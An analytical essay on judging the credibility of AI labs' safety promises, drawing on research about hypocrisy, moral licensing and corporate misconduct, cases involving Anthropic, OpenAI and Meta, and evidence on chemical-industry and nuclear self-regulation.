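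Bayes' rule roughly implies that how much a lapse should lower belief in a safety promise depends on what caused it. Suppose a lab's filter against biological weapons fails because an engineer overlooked a way around it. This is a competence violation, a lapse that observers put down to error or lack of skill. Because good engineers also overlook things, it should lower belief in the lab's ability somewhat and belief in its honesty hardly at all. If the lab knew about the hole and told the public that the filter worked, it committed an integrity violation, a lapse that observers put down to dishonesty or bad values. No technical difficulty stopped the lab from telling the truth, so this should lower belief in its honesty. A skilled lab can recover from a competence violation by building a filter that withstands months of attack, because a lab without the skill couldn't do that. Recovering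 from an integrity violation is harder, because a dishonest lab could also publish ten accurate reports.

However, the asymmetry depends on the dishonesty being serious. Rusconi and colleagues asked 48 Italian students about 15 moral traits, without using the word "very". For example, the students estimated how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly and how likely a dishonest person was to behave honestly. On average, they rated good people about 6 percentage points more likely to act out of character than bad people were, the reverse of the pattern for extreme traits. For eight ability traits, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. In a second study, 52 students estimated how many acts out of ten would be out of character. The result for morality was the same after accounting for how common the students thought each trait was, and later studies found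 it again with concrete examples of behaviour and with American participants.

If ordinary good people sometimes shade the truth, then a small untruth is weak evidence of bad character. Rusconi and colleagues discuss earlier work consistent with this. Bad acts dominated people's impressions of a man who had caused an accident and run away, despite good deeds of similar size, but not when his offence was pushing to the front of a queue. Similarly, a vague press release from an AI lab is a minor lapse and should lower belief in the lab's safety promises less than falsified test results would.

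Rusconi and colleagues suggest that self-protection is part of why people expect lapses from good people, since trusting a bad person can do more harm than doubting a good one. That is a sensible reason for caution, but people can act cautiously without changing their estimate of how likely a lab is to be honest. Suppose a regulator thinks wrongly trusting a lab would be ten times as harmful as wrongly distrusting it. It should then demand outside checks even from a lab it considers 90% likely to be sincere. It can do so without claiming to have found evidence of deceit, so the lab need not take the demand as an accusation.

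Observers may also let their view of a lab's honesty affect their view of its skill. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 participants on how information about morality affects impressions of ability, and vice versa. Judging by its title, people more readily infer a lack of ability from immorality than the reverse. That inference is doubtful for an AI lab, because talented engineers can work for dishonest managers, and a lab that hid a breach may still have excellent security.

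### Hypocrisy as a false signal

A lab that releases a poorly tested model will usually attract more anger if it has spent years criticising others for recklessness. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, proposed that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely signals that they behave well themselves. On this view, people object much less to a hypocrite's inconsistency or weak will than to their undeserved good reputation.

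The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested this idea. In the first, 619 people read about characters discussing a misdeed, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning the misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". Similarly, a lab may improve its image more by condemning a rival's carelessness than by describing its own testing.

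The third study compared three people who had committed the same minor offence, such as downloading music illegally. One had condemned it beforehand, one had denied doing it, and one had kept quiet. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the hypocrite an average of 32, the liar 36 and the silent offender 45. The gap between the hypocrite and the liar is small, so the more secure finding is that both scored clearly lower than the offender who had made no claim to virtue.

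The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned the offence but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no worse than people who committed the offence and said nothing. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious offence did not help. A confession helped only if it corrected the false impression that the condemnation had created.

A lab could apply this by describing the weak points in its commitments before anyone else finds them. If it says it believes in pausing but might not manage to pause alone, readers would have no reason to feel deceived by a later failure to pause. The admission also makes its other statements somewhat easier to believe, because an insincere lab would prefer to keep quiet. But the promise to pause is still as doubtful as the lab said. Participants in these experiments rated how much they liked and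 trusted a person, and being more likeable doesn't make a lab more likely to keep a safeguard.

The timing of a company's statements also matters. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz gave consumers conflicting information about a firm's social responsibility. The firm seemed more hypocritical when its statements came before the bad conduct than when they came after it. Bayes' rule gives some support to this reaction, since a firm can break its word only if it has already given it. It gives less support to leniency toward a firm that states its principles after a scandal, because the firm may have reformed or may be limiting the damage, and outsiders can't tell which from the statement alone.

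Later work separates deceit from failure more carefully. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, trace the impression of hypocrisy to two sources, deceptive practices and mere inconsistency. Six studies in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* examined a similar distinction between firms that fell short of their stated results and firms whose conduct revealed an ulterior motive, such as lobbying against environmental rules while claiming to fight climate change. Both kinds of conflict led people to see the firm as hypocritical and write harsh posts about it. Someone trying to predict a lab's behaviour has reason to treat them differently, because a sincere lab could easily miss a target for hiring security staff but would be much less likely to lobby in private against a safety law it praised in public.

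In *Behavioral Integrity* (2002), the management scholar Tony Simons defined behavioural integrity as the perceived pattern of alignment between someone's words and deeds, covering both promises kept and values lived up to. The concept does not assess whether the values are good. A manager who openly cares only about profit, and acts accordingly, can score highly. So could an AI lab that announced it would race as fast as possible and then did. Observers would be right to believe what the lab said about its plans, and to conclude from those plans that they were in danger.

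Behavioural integrity is a matter of perception, so it can fall when people disagree about whether a lab broke a promise or only changed it, as they do over Anthropic's framework. Observers should check what the lab wrote and did before treating such a fall as evidence of insincerity.

### When candour costs more than hypocrisy

In six studies with 3,545 participants, people often placed more trust in a hypocrite who condemned all lying than in a realist who had said that lying was sometimes acceptable, even though both told equivalent lies (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*). This is some of the best evidence against the prediction that, if people punish false signals, a company should do better by making modest promises and keeping them.

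In the first study, participants read an interview with an imaginary politician from their own party, who said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it is sometimes okay. They then learned that he had made a false claim about where his campaign money came from. The 1,021 people in the final analysis considered him more hypocritical if he had said lying was never okay, but they were also more willing to vote for him and rated him more moral, by about half a standard deviation. They also expected him to be more honest in future. In the statistical analysis, that expectation affected moral ratings more than four times as strongly as perceived hypocrisy did.

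Two further studies measured opinions before and after the lie. The lie lowered opinions of the absolutist, but participants still rated him above the man with the flexible view. Even participants who privately thought that lying was sometimes okay marked down the man with the flexible view. Saying that lying is "rarely okay" drew a smaller penalty than saying it is "sometimes okay".

Under Bayes' rule, a person's statement that lying is never okay should raise belief in his honesty only to the extent that honest people say it more often than dishonest ones. Such statements are easy to make. Of 154 people whom Huppert and colleagues surveyed in a university laboratory, 10% privately believed that lying is never okay, while 29% said they would take that position in public if they wanted to win trust. Once the speaker has broken his own rule for selfish reasons, the statement should count for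 very little. A person who says that lying is sometimes acceptable does reveal something about his standards, and this may predict more lies. But the experiments measured whom people trusted and did not test whether those who say lying is never okay actually lie less.

This gives AI labs an unwelcome incentive to make absolute promises. A company that promises never to release a dangerous model, and then releases one, might keep more of the public's trust than a rival that explained from the start when it would release one. An informed observer should trust the rival's promise more. It covers fewer cases, but it is a better guide to what the company will do, and later conduct that fits the stated exceptions is not a new deception.

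The candid person admits different things in the two sets of experiments, which makes the results easier to reconcile. Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrite says the act is wrong and admits doing it anyway, whereas Huppert's flexible politician says the act is sometimes right. People seem to forgive an admitted failure to meet a standard more readily than a lower standard. They would probably judge a lab that says it ought to stop but may be unable to less harshly than one that says stopping would be a mistake. That would give outsiders no reason to expect the first lab to stop more often.

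In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued that honesty about AI's risks is no worse for public trust than the alternative and may be better. He thought that advertisements promising a cure for cancer would seem deceptive, but that actually curing cancer would build trust. His view is compatible with both sets of findings, which concern candour about one's own conduct, because a company can warn that a technology is dangerous without admitting that it might break its word.

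### From imaginary strangers to AI companies

An experiment on corporate honesty about AI gives a further reason not to treat public anger as a measure of evidence. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) presented 401 people with companies that either told the truth or lied about whether they used AI. Participants judged a firm that falsely denied using AI more harshly than one that denied it truthfully, and a sense of betrayal accounted for the difference. Falsely boasting about using AI had no effect on their judgements, although it was also a lie and so, on the face of it, should also have reduced the firm's credibility. Perhaps people expect firms to exaggerate, in which case a boast is weak evidence about any one firm. A lab that overstates its safety work might then be blamed less than one that denies a danger it knows about, although this experiment did not test safety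 promises.

The other studies are further removed from AI labs. In most of them, participants judged a stranger from a few sentences, which stated as fact that the stranger had lied or broken a rule. Real accusations against labs are usually in dispute, and labs have lawyers and communications teams to contest them. Participants also had nothing at stake when they rated a fictional character. Huppert and colleagues partly addressed this problem with economic games in which participants dealt with one another, and participants still preferred absolutists.

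The asymmetry between lies and mistakes also applies differently to a company than to an individual, because the person who lied for a company may not be the one who decides whether to lie again. In a lab of several thousand people, the manager who concealed a breach may have left before the next promise falls due, or may be in charge of keeping it. An outsider who can find out which is true has better evidence than the lapse alone.

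The short scenarios also leave out a lab's history and its rivals. Someone who follows a lab for years can see which promises it kept when doing so was against its interests, and whether it told the truth when that was embarrassing. Such behavior is evidence of sincerity because an insincere lab would be much less likely to do the same. For example, an observer might think a lab is 60% likely to be sincere. If the lab then keeps a promise that sincere labs keep 90% of the time and insincere labs keep 10% of the time, that estimate should rise to about 93%. If the promise was so easy to keep that both kinds of lab would have kept it, the estimate should stay at 60%.

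## Does misconduct unrelated to safety count against safety promises?

A lab can keep every safety promise and still cheat its suppliers, copy books it hasn't paid for or exaggerate what its products can do. People disagree about whether such conduct makes its safety promises less credible. Some think character is general, so a company that cheats authors will also cheat when it tests a dangerous model. Others think conduct depends on the area of life or type of moral question involved. On their view, a lab could be careless about copyright and scrupulous about biological weapons, and its good work on safety might earn it some leniency when it misbehaves elsewhere.

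Misconduct unrelated to safety should lower an informed outsider's trust in a lab's safety promises only to the extent that misconduct in one area makes it more likely in another. How people react to misconduct is a separate matter, but it helps explain how arguments about labs develop.

### When good deeds excuse bad ones

*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) tested when a person's good deeds make observers more willing to excuse later bad behaviour. In a pilot study, good deeds made participants more forgiving. In the next study, good deeds led participants to excuse blatant wrongdoing only if it was in a different domain. For example, a record of fighting drug use among teenagers led them to excuse sexual harassment. Participants saw blatant wrongdoing in the same domain as hypocritical.

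Psychologists explain the leniency in two ways, which *Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes as good deeds balancing out bad ones or reframing them. In the moral credit account, good deeds build up a surplus that a bad deed draws on, so observers agree that the act was wrong but forgive it. In the moral credentials account, good deeds change what observers think happened. *CEO hypocrisy*, a study of executive pay, applies both accounts to companies and adds that credentials can help even when the good and bad deeds are in the same domain, if the bad act is ambiguous.

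If a lab respected for careful testing underpaid its contractors, its safety work might earn it moral credit. If it knowingly released an untested model, its reputation for careful testing would make it look hypocritical. If one of its reports had an unexplained missing test result, that reputation would act as a credential, and many readers would assume a clerical error.

Moral credentials are easier to defend than moral credit. A lab that has published ten embarrassing results is less likely than most to have hidden another, so it is reasonable to interpret the gap charitably until more is known. Moral credit has no such justification, because forgiving the lab for underpaying its contractors doesn't make it less likely to do so again.

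Merritt and her co-authors reviewed evidence that good deeds can also free the people who do them to behave worse, because they are less afraid of seeming immoral. A later review co-written by Effron judged the effect reliable but modest, and found that planning to do good can be enough to produce it. If lab leaders react the same way, announcing a safety framework could make it easier for them to cut corners, much as Brunsson argued that talk can compensate for action. However, this research is about individuals. The effect also seems most likely when people take a good deed as proof that they aren't bad, and less likely when they see morality as central to who they are. Staff who joined a lab for its mission may therefore be less prone to it.

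### How outsiders react to companies

*The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2008) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against firms between 1993 and 2003. It used an event study, which compares the change in a firm's share price after some news with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Firms lost less if they had done socially responsible work for society at large, but work that benefited their trading partners gave no such protection. By analogy, a lab might gain more protection from publishing safety research that anyone can use than from treating its business customers well.

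Jay Janney and Steve Gove's 2011 study of the stock option backdating scandal looked more directly at whether it matters if a company's misconduct is in the same domain as its good reputation. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day the company granted it. Some companies falsely recorded an earlier grant date, when the price was lower, to give their executives a hidden gain. Janney and Gove found that a general reputation for social responsibility partly protected a company's share price when the news came out, but a reputation for good governance, the domain of the scandal, made investors' reaction worse.

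Evidence from press coverage of executive pay is similar but messier. *CEO hypocrisy* covers 10,169 observations of 2,882 chief executives at 1,868 listed American firms from 1992 to 2007. The researchers estimated each executive's normal pay from factors such as the firm's size, performance and industry, and treated pay above that level as excessive. They then counted critical articles about the executive's pay in the following year.

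Among firms whose excess pay was in the top fifth, those with the highest score for philanthropy could expect about 53% more critical coverage than those with the lowest. A top score for treatment of employees was associated with about 69% less criticism, and a top score for diversity with about 34% less. Environmental work made no clear difference.

The researchers argue that a generous firm with an overpaid boss looks hypocritical because charity and high pay both concern the fair distribution of money. They class diversity as a separate domain that earns moral credit. Good treatment of employees, they say, serves as a credential because it suggests that the firm rewards everybody well. But employee benefits also concern the distribution of money, so if those firms had received harsher coverage, the researchers could have attributed it to hypocrisy. Environmental work should have earned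 moral credit but apparently did not. These boundaries are too flexible to settle whether book piracy belongs to the same domain as AI safety. A critic will say that both concern a company's duty to the public, and a defender will say that piracy concerns property while safety concerns catastrophe.

*CSR as Reputation Insurance* (Minor and Morgan, 2011) studied companies with mixed records, not whether their good and bad conduct fell in the same domain. It examined 184 product recalls by large American companies between 1991 and 2006 and measured the change in share price beyond what market movements explained. Companies with good ratings for social responsibility and no warnings for doing harm gained 1.1% on average. Companies with neither lost 0.5%, those with only the warnings lost 0.9%, and those with both lost 2.5%. Minor and Morgan interpreted the last result as a sign that investors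 saw the good works as a cover for harm. However, that group had only 27 recalls, and the results varied so much that the gap between 2.5% and 0.9% could easily be chance.

A court's verdict against a firm seems to damage its reputation more than an accusation does, at least for well-regarded firms. In *Shame on who?*, Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020) compared news of corporate misconduct with yearly changes in *Fortune* magazine's reputation ratings, which come from executives, directors and financial analysts. Across 1,518 observations, they found no general loss of reputation after a report of misconduct. Firms in the top quarter for social performance lost about a third of a point on a 0-to-10 scale when a court found them culpable. Firms in the bottom quarter lost reputation when the victims were people such as children or the very poor, even without a court finding.

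These studies measure what outsiders did, and none checks whether they were right to expect more misconduct. A share price can fall because investors expect a fine, and a journalist may criticise a philanthropic company because the contrast makes a better story. Criticism can still change the conduct it targets. *CEO hypocrisy* found that excess pay at philanthropic firms fell in the year after the press criticised it.

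### Does one kind of misconduct predict another?

The best evidence that misconduct spreads across domains comes from accounting research. In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) gathered US federal enforcement actions over product safety, competition law, workers' safety and rights, and the environment. Their data covered 4,621 firms from 1994 to 2011. They ranked each firm against others in its industry, averaged its record over five years so that one bad year would not dominate, and then checked whether the firm later misreported its finances.

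Firms with worse records were more likely to have problems with their financial reporting. An increase of one standard deviation in past violations, roughly the typical distance between a firm and the average, was associated with a 12.5% higher chance of having to correct published accounts. The chance of enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, was 25% higher, and the chance of a shareholder lawsuit was 11% higher. These are relative increases, so if an average firm had a 4% chance of facing SEC enforcement, the firm with the worse record would have a 5% chance. That difference is worth knowing about, but it would not justify assuming that a firm with past violations is also lying in its accounts.

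*Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* (Miller, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a larger database of penalties and a different method, which matched penalised firms with otherwise similar ones. Firms penalised for non-financial violations were more likely to correct their accounts, both in the same year and later. Corrections can follow from honest mistakes as well as fraud, so some of the link may reflect poor management rather than dishonesty.

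Miller describes three ways misconduct in one area could be connected to misconduct in another, and each would mean something different for an AI lab.

- A culture that tolerates rule-breaking would lower belief in the lab's sincerity.
- Weak internal controls, such as a poor audit department, would make it likelier that the lab breaks promises by accident.
- Shared financial pressure could lead managers to cut spending on safety and also to flatter the accounts. It would make every expensive promise less credible, even at a lab whose leaders meant what they said.

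Kedia and colleagues followed chief executives who moved between firms and found some support for the role of culture. The chief executive mattered, but a firm's record still predicted misreporting after they accounted for who was in charge. Replacing a lab's leader might therefore leave some of the problem in place. Kedia and colleagues also cite a 1987 study of 212 corporate ethics codes that found little or no connection between the codes and illegal conduct. A firm's violations seem to be a better guide to its conduct than its published values.

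The role of pressure is clearest in research on wage theft, the illegal withholding of workers' pay. Raghunandan's *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* found that wage theft was more common at firms that had just met or narrowly beaten their earnings targets, and when executives faced less personal liability. Firms that got away with wage theft tended to commit financial misconduct later, and firms that got caught were more likely to shift to it. Punishment may move misconduct elsewhere without reducing the pressure behind it. Miller reports that Raghunandan and Ruchti found a similar pattern in workplace safety, where firms fined in one American state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. By the same logic, a lab that pays heavily for breaking copyright law may become more careful only about copyright.

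Problems in one domain don't always accompany problems in another. Miller cites research on Taiwanese firms that found no link between weak controls over operations and corrections to the accounts. All these studies count only discovered misconduct, and a firm under close scrutiny may be caught more often for every kind. Kedia and colleagues partly answer this objection. SEC officials told them that the agency found misreporting mainly through whistleblowers, not through records of other violations.

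The firms in this research are mostly large, established companies, and the outcome studied is false or mistaken accounts. Nobody has tested whether copyright infringement or exaggerated advertising predicts broken AI safety promises. The nearest comparison depends on what a lab did wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019) separates operational decisions taken to boost performance, such as putting off maintenance, from misrepresenting performance to investors. Outsiders have reason to doubt a lab's promises to wait if it has taken an illegal shortcut to save time, and to doubt its reports if it has misrepresented its products. The subject of the misconduct matters less than whether the lab would have to resist the same temptation to keep its safety promise.

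### Three cases at AI labs

Anthropic's use of pirated books is unusually well documented because a federal judge examined it. The writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on their books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not excuse downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. In September 2025, before a trial on the piracy, Anthropic settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

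The ruling gives fairly direct evidence that Anthropic broke rules for speed. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what Dario Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". Following a safety framework while rivals move ahead is also slow and difficult. If Anthropic's leaders excused the piracy by saying they had to keep up, they could excuse shortening a safety test the same way. The ruling gives much less evidence about Anthropic's honesty, because it concerned copying and not what the company told the public.

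Three facts limit how much Anthropic's downloading of pirated books counts against its safety promises. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, before it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It later spent heavily on buying and scanning printed books, although it kept the pirated copies. Meta also downloaded books from Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries that Anthropic used.

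How common the practice was matters most when comparing labs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab is sincere about safety, and that 40% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere ones would use pirated books. Learning of the piracy should lower the observer's belief that the lab is sincere to 50%. If the practice was so common that 70% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones would do it, that belief should fall only to about 57%. In that case, the observer would learn little about that lab's character, but a good deal about how readily companies in the industry break rules that slow them down.

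The dispute over ChatGPT's "Sky" voice is much more ambiguous. In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson said the voice sounded eerily like her own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her to voice the product the previous autumn, and she had refused. Around the time of the product's launch, Altman posted the single word "her", apparently referring to a film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress and was not an imitation. *The Washington Post* reported that the company had hired that actress months before Altman approached Johansson.

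Whether people already trusted OpenAI could determine if they saw the Johansson episode as a coincidence and a careless joke or as a company imitating a voice it had been refused. This is how moral credentials work. Some evidence supports the charitable reading, since no court found that OpenAI had broken a rule, and the hiring dates are evidence against a plan to replace Johansson after she refused. The episode should barely change estimates of how likely OpenAI is to keep a safety promise. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff also look like an ordinary business matter, but they are far more relevant because they could discourage people from speaking about safety.

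The dispute over Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 was closer to safety work because it concerned the reporting of test results. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta got that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The model it released for download was different and ranked much lower. Meta's announcement did mention an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised to appeal to human voters.

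Nobody's safety depended on that ranking, but safety reports could have the same problem. A lab could test a version of a model with strong safeguards, publish the reassuring results and release a version that behaves differently. Readers of Meta's later safety reports therefore have good reason to check that the tested model is the one Meta released.

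## Do voluntary safety programmes work in other industries?

Since 1989, chemical companies have made promises comparable to AI labs' safety frameworks. American law requires chemical plants to report how much of each toxic substance they release, so economists could check whether companies that promised to improve did so faster than those that made no promise.

### A code without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful firm could do little by itself to win back trust.

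In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A firm could comply by redesigning its production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

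Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Firms could move at their own pace as long as they reported some progress. The association said it would expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this restraint, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

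Some scholars thought such a programme could work without penalties. Executives from the better firms could embarrass the laggards in private meetings, and engineers could learn cheaper ways to cut waste at the association's workshops. Members might also come to care more about people living near their plants.

Sceptics expected adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the most eager to join, and moral hazard, in which firms make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

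### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, and these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to belong, which is consistent with adverse selection, so membership was not evidence that a firm was clean. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully or needed fewer workers for the same output.

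Members also improved no faster than other firms. In the simpler statistical models, they improved significantly more slowly. King and Lenox then used a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time, and membership no longer had a significant effect. However, this model estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

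King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, firms outside the programme cut their total emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. The results give good reason to doubt that the programme made its members improve faster, but weaker reason to think it slowed their improvement.

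Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The trade association could have cited this as proof that its programme worked, and only a comparison with non-members showed otherwise. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the firms that had not joined.

The programme was probably better at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry created the programme. King and Lenox suggest why the two results might go together. An agreement among fishermen has to protect the fish because overfishing destroys their livelihood, but chemical firms had joined forces to protect their reputation, which they could do by changing people's opinions while the pollution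 continued.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with better data. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their main concern was that firms choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in unrecorded ways. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the individual plant. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey made Dow more willing to join, its Louisiana plant would enter the programme too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

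On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found that membership raised pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, and only in some analyses. The method also assumes that a firm's plants do not share ways of cutting pollution. But neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

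### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but the firms that joined may have been running more dangerous plants to begin with.

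To allow for this, they looked at the share of each firm's toxic pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules already required it to control. A firm with a large share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it had more reason to join. The equipment that removes these pollutants from waste air does not prevent explosions or falls, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

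By this method, joining the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. In a separate analysis of accidents that involved chemical leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or violations of safety rules related to the programme's codes, the researchers estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, or about 86%. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

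The main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They are also inconsistent, because they imply that the programme prevented more accidents in the second group than in the first, which includes the second. When the researchers matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but the 69% figure is unreliable.

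Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each cost the firm. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers have an interest in avoiding one. Firms can often prevent accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention. The programme encouraged this by requiring plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign the annual reports. At quarterly meetings, chief executives from leading firms could also press the others to comply. Reducing pollution, however, often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. The law did not restrict some of the pollutants, so a firm that spent money on cutting them might get nothing back.

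The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that only the early years or the earliest members benefited, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The federal government had also introduced its own standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992. A voluntary programme can make a difference before regulation is in place, but that advantage disappears once every company has to meet the same standard.

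### What certification added

Responsible Care required members to be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, tested this by calling 192 member plants and asking nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, so about one plant in ten was as open as the programme required. Four years later, the association began having companies review one another, but these reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. Li and colleagues report that when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

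From 2005, the association required every member to have an independent body certify its management system, with the first round to be completed by the end of 2007. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) examined accidents from 1996 to 2010 at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification began with the change at plants outside the programme, and found no significant effect.

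Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used the same change in the rules to study 821 plants over the same years. They found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions either. This is evidence against blaming the programme's early failure on the lack of outside certification.

The accident study could have missed a modest benefit because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 draft, which used a larger sample, plants had only 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years of data. But there are good reasons to think certification alone would change little. The certifiers assessed whether a firm had a proper system for setting goals, acting on them and checking the results. A firm could have an excellent system and still set modest goals. This is the means-ends gap that Bromley and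 Powell described. Here, an outside body also confirms that the firm has carried out its policy.

Certification also added little where firms already wanted to do what the programme asked. Li and colleagues think this explains their result, since avoiding accidents is in every plant's interest. Firms had less reason of their own to reduce pollution, so a certificate needed to come with a penalty for poor results, or with information that customers and regulators could use to pressure the firm.

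Li and colleagues say that the association refused repeated requests for its membership records, so they had to assume that firms which belonged in both 2001 and 2005 had also belonged in the years between.

### Why nuclear power was different

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to evaluate how well each plant is run. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

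Rees's title refers to the companies' main reason for cooperating, which was that a serious accident at any reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry supported INPO because it recognised that every company was exposed to the actions of every other. The industry also gave INPO the authority to pressure individual members.

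Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, but nuclear companies depended on one another financially too. Under a federal law, the owners of American reactors share the cost of compensating the public after a major accident. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers. He also argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which, if true, means that membership was not really voluntary.

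INPO was also easier to run. It had 27 members, according to the NRC's report, while the chemical association had about 180. Regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so they could share good safety methods without losing customers. INPO's inspectors included experienced plant operators, who knew where to look for trouble. Rees describes how INPO's head presented the plants' grades at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among colleagues who knew it was badly run.

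If embarrassment failed, the NRC, a government agency, could close a plant. INPO usually kept its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could remain polite most of the time because its members knew that the NRC could intervene.

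The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Nearly every company joined INPO at about the same time, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with. The government was also tightening its own supervision after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

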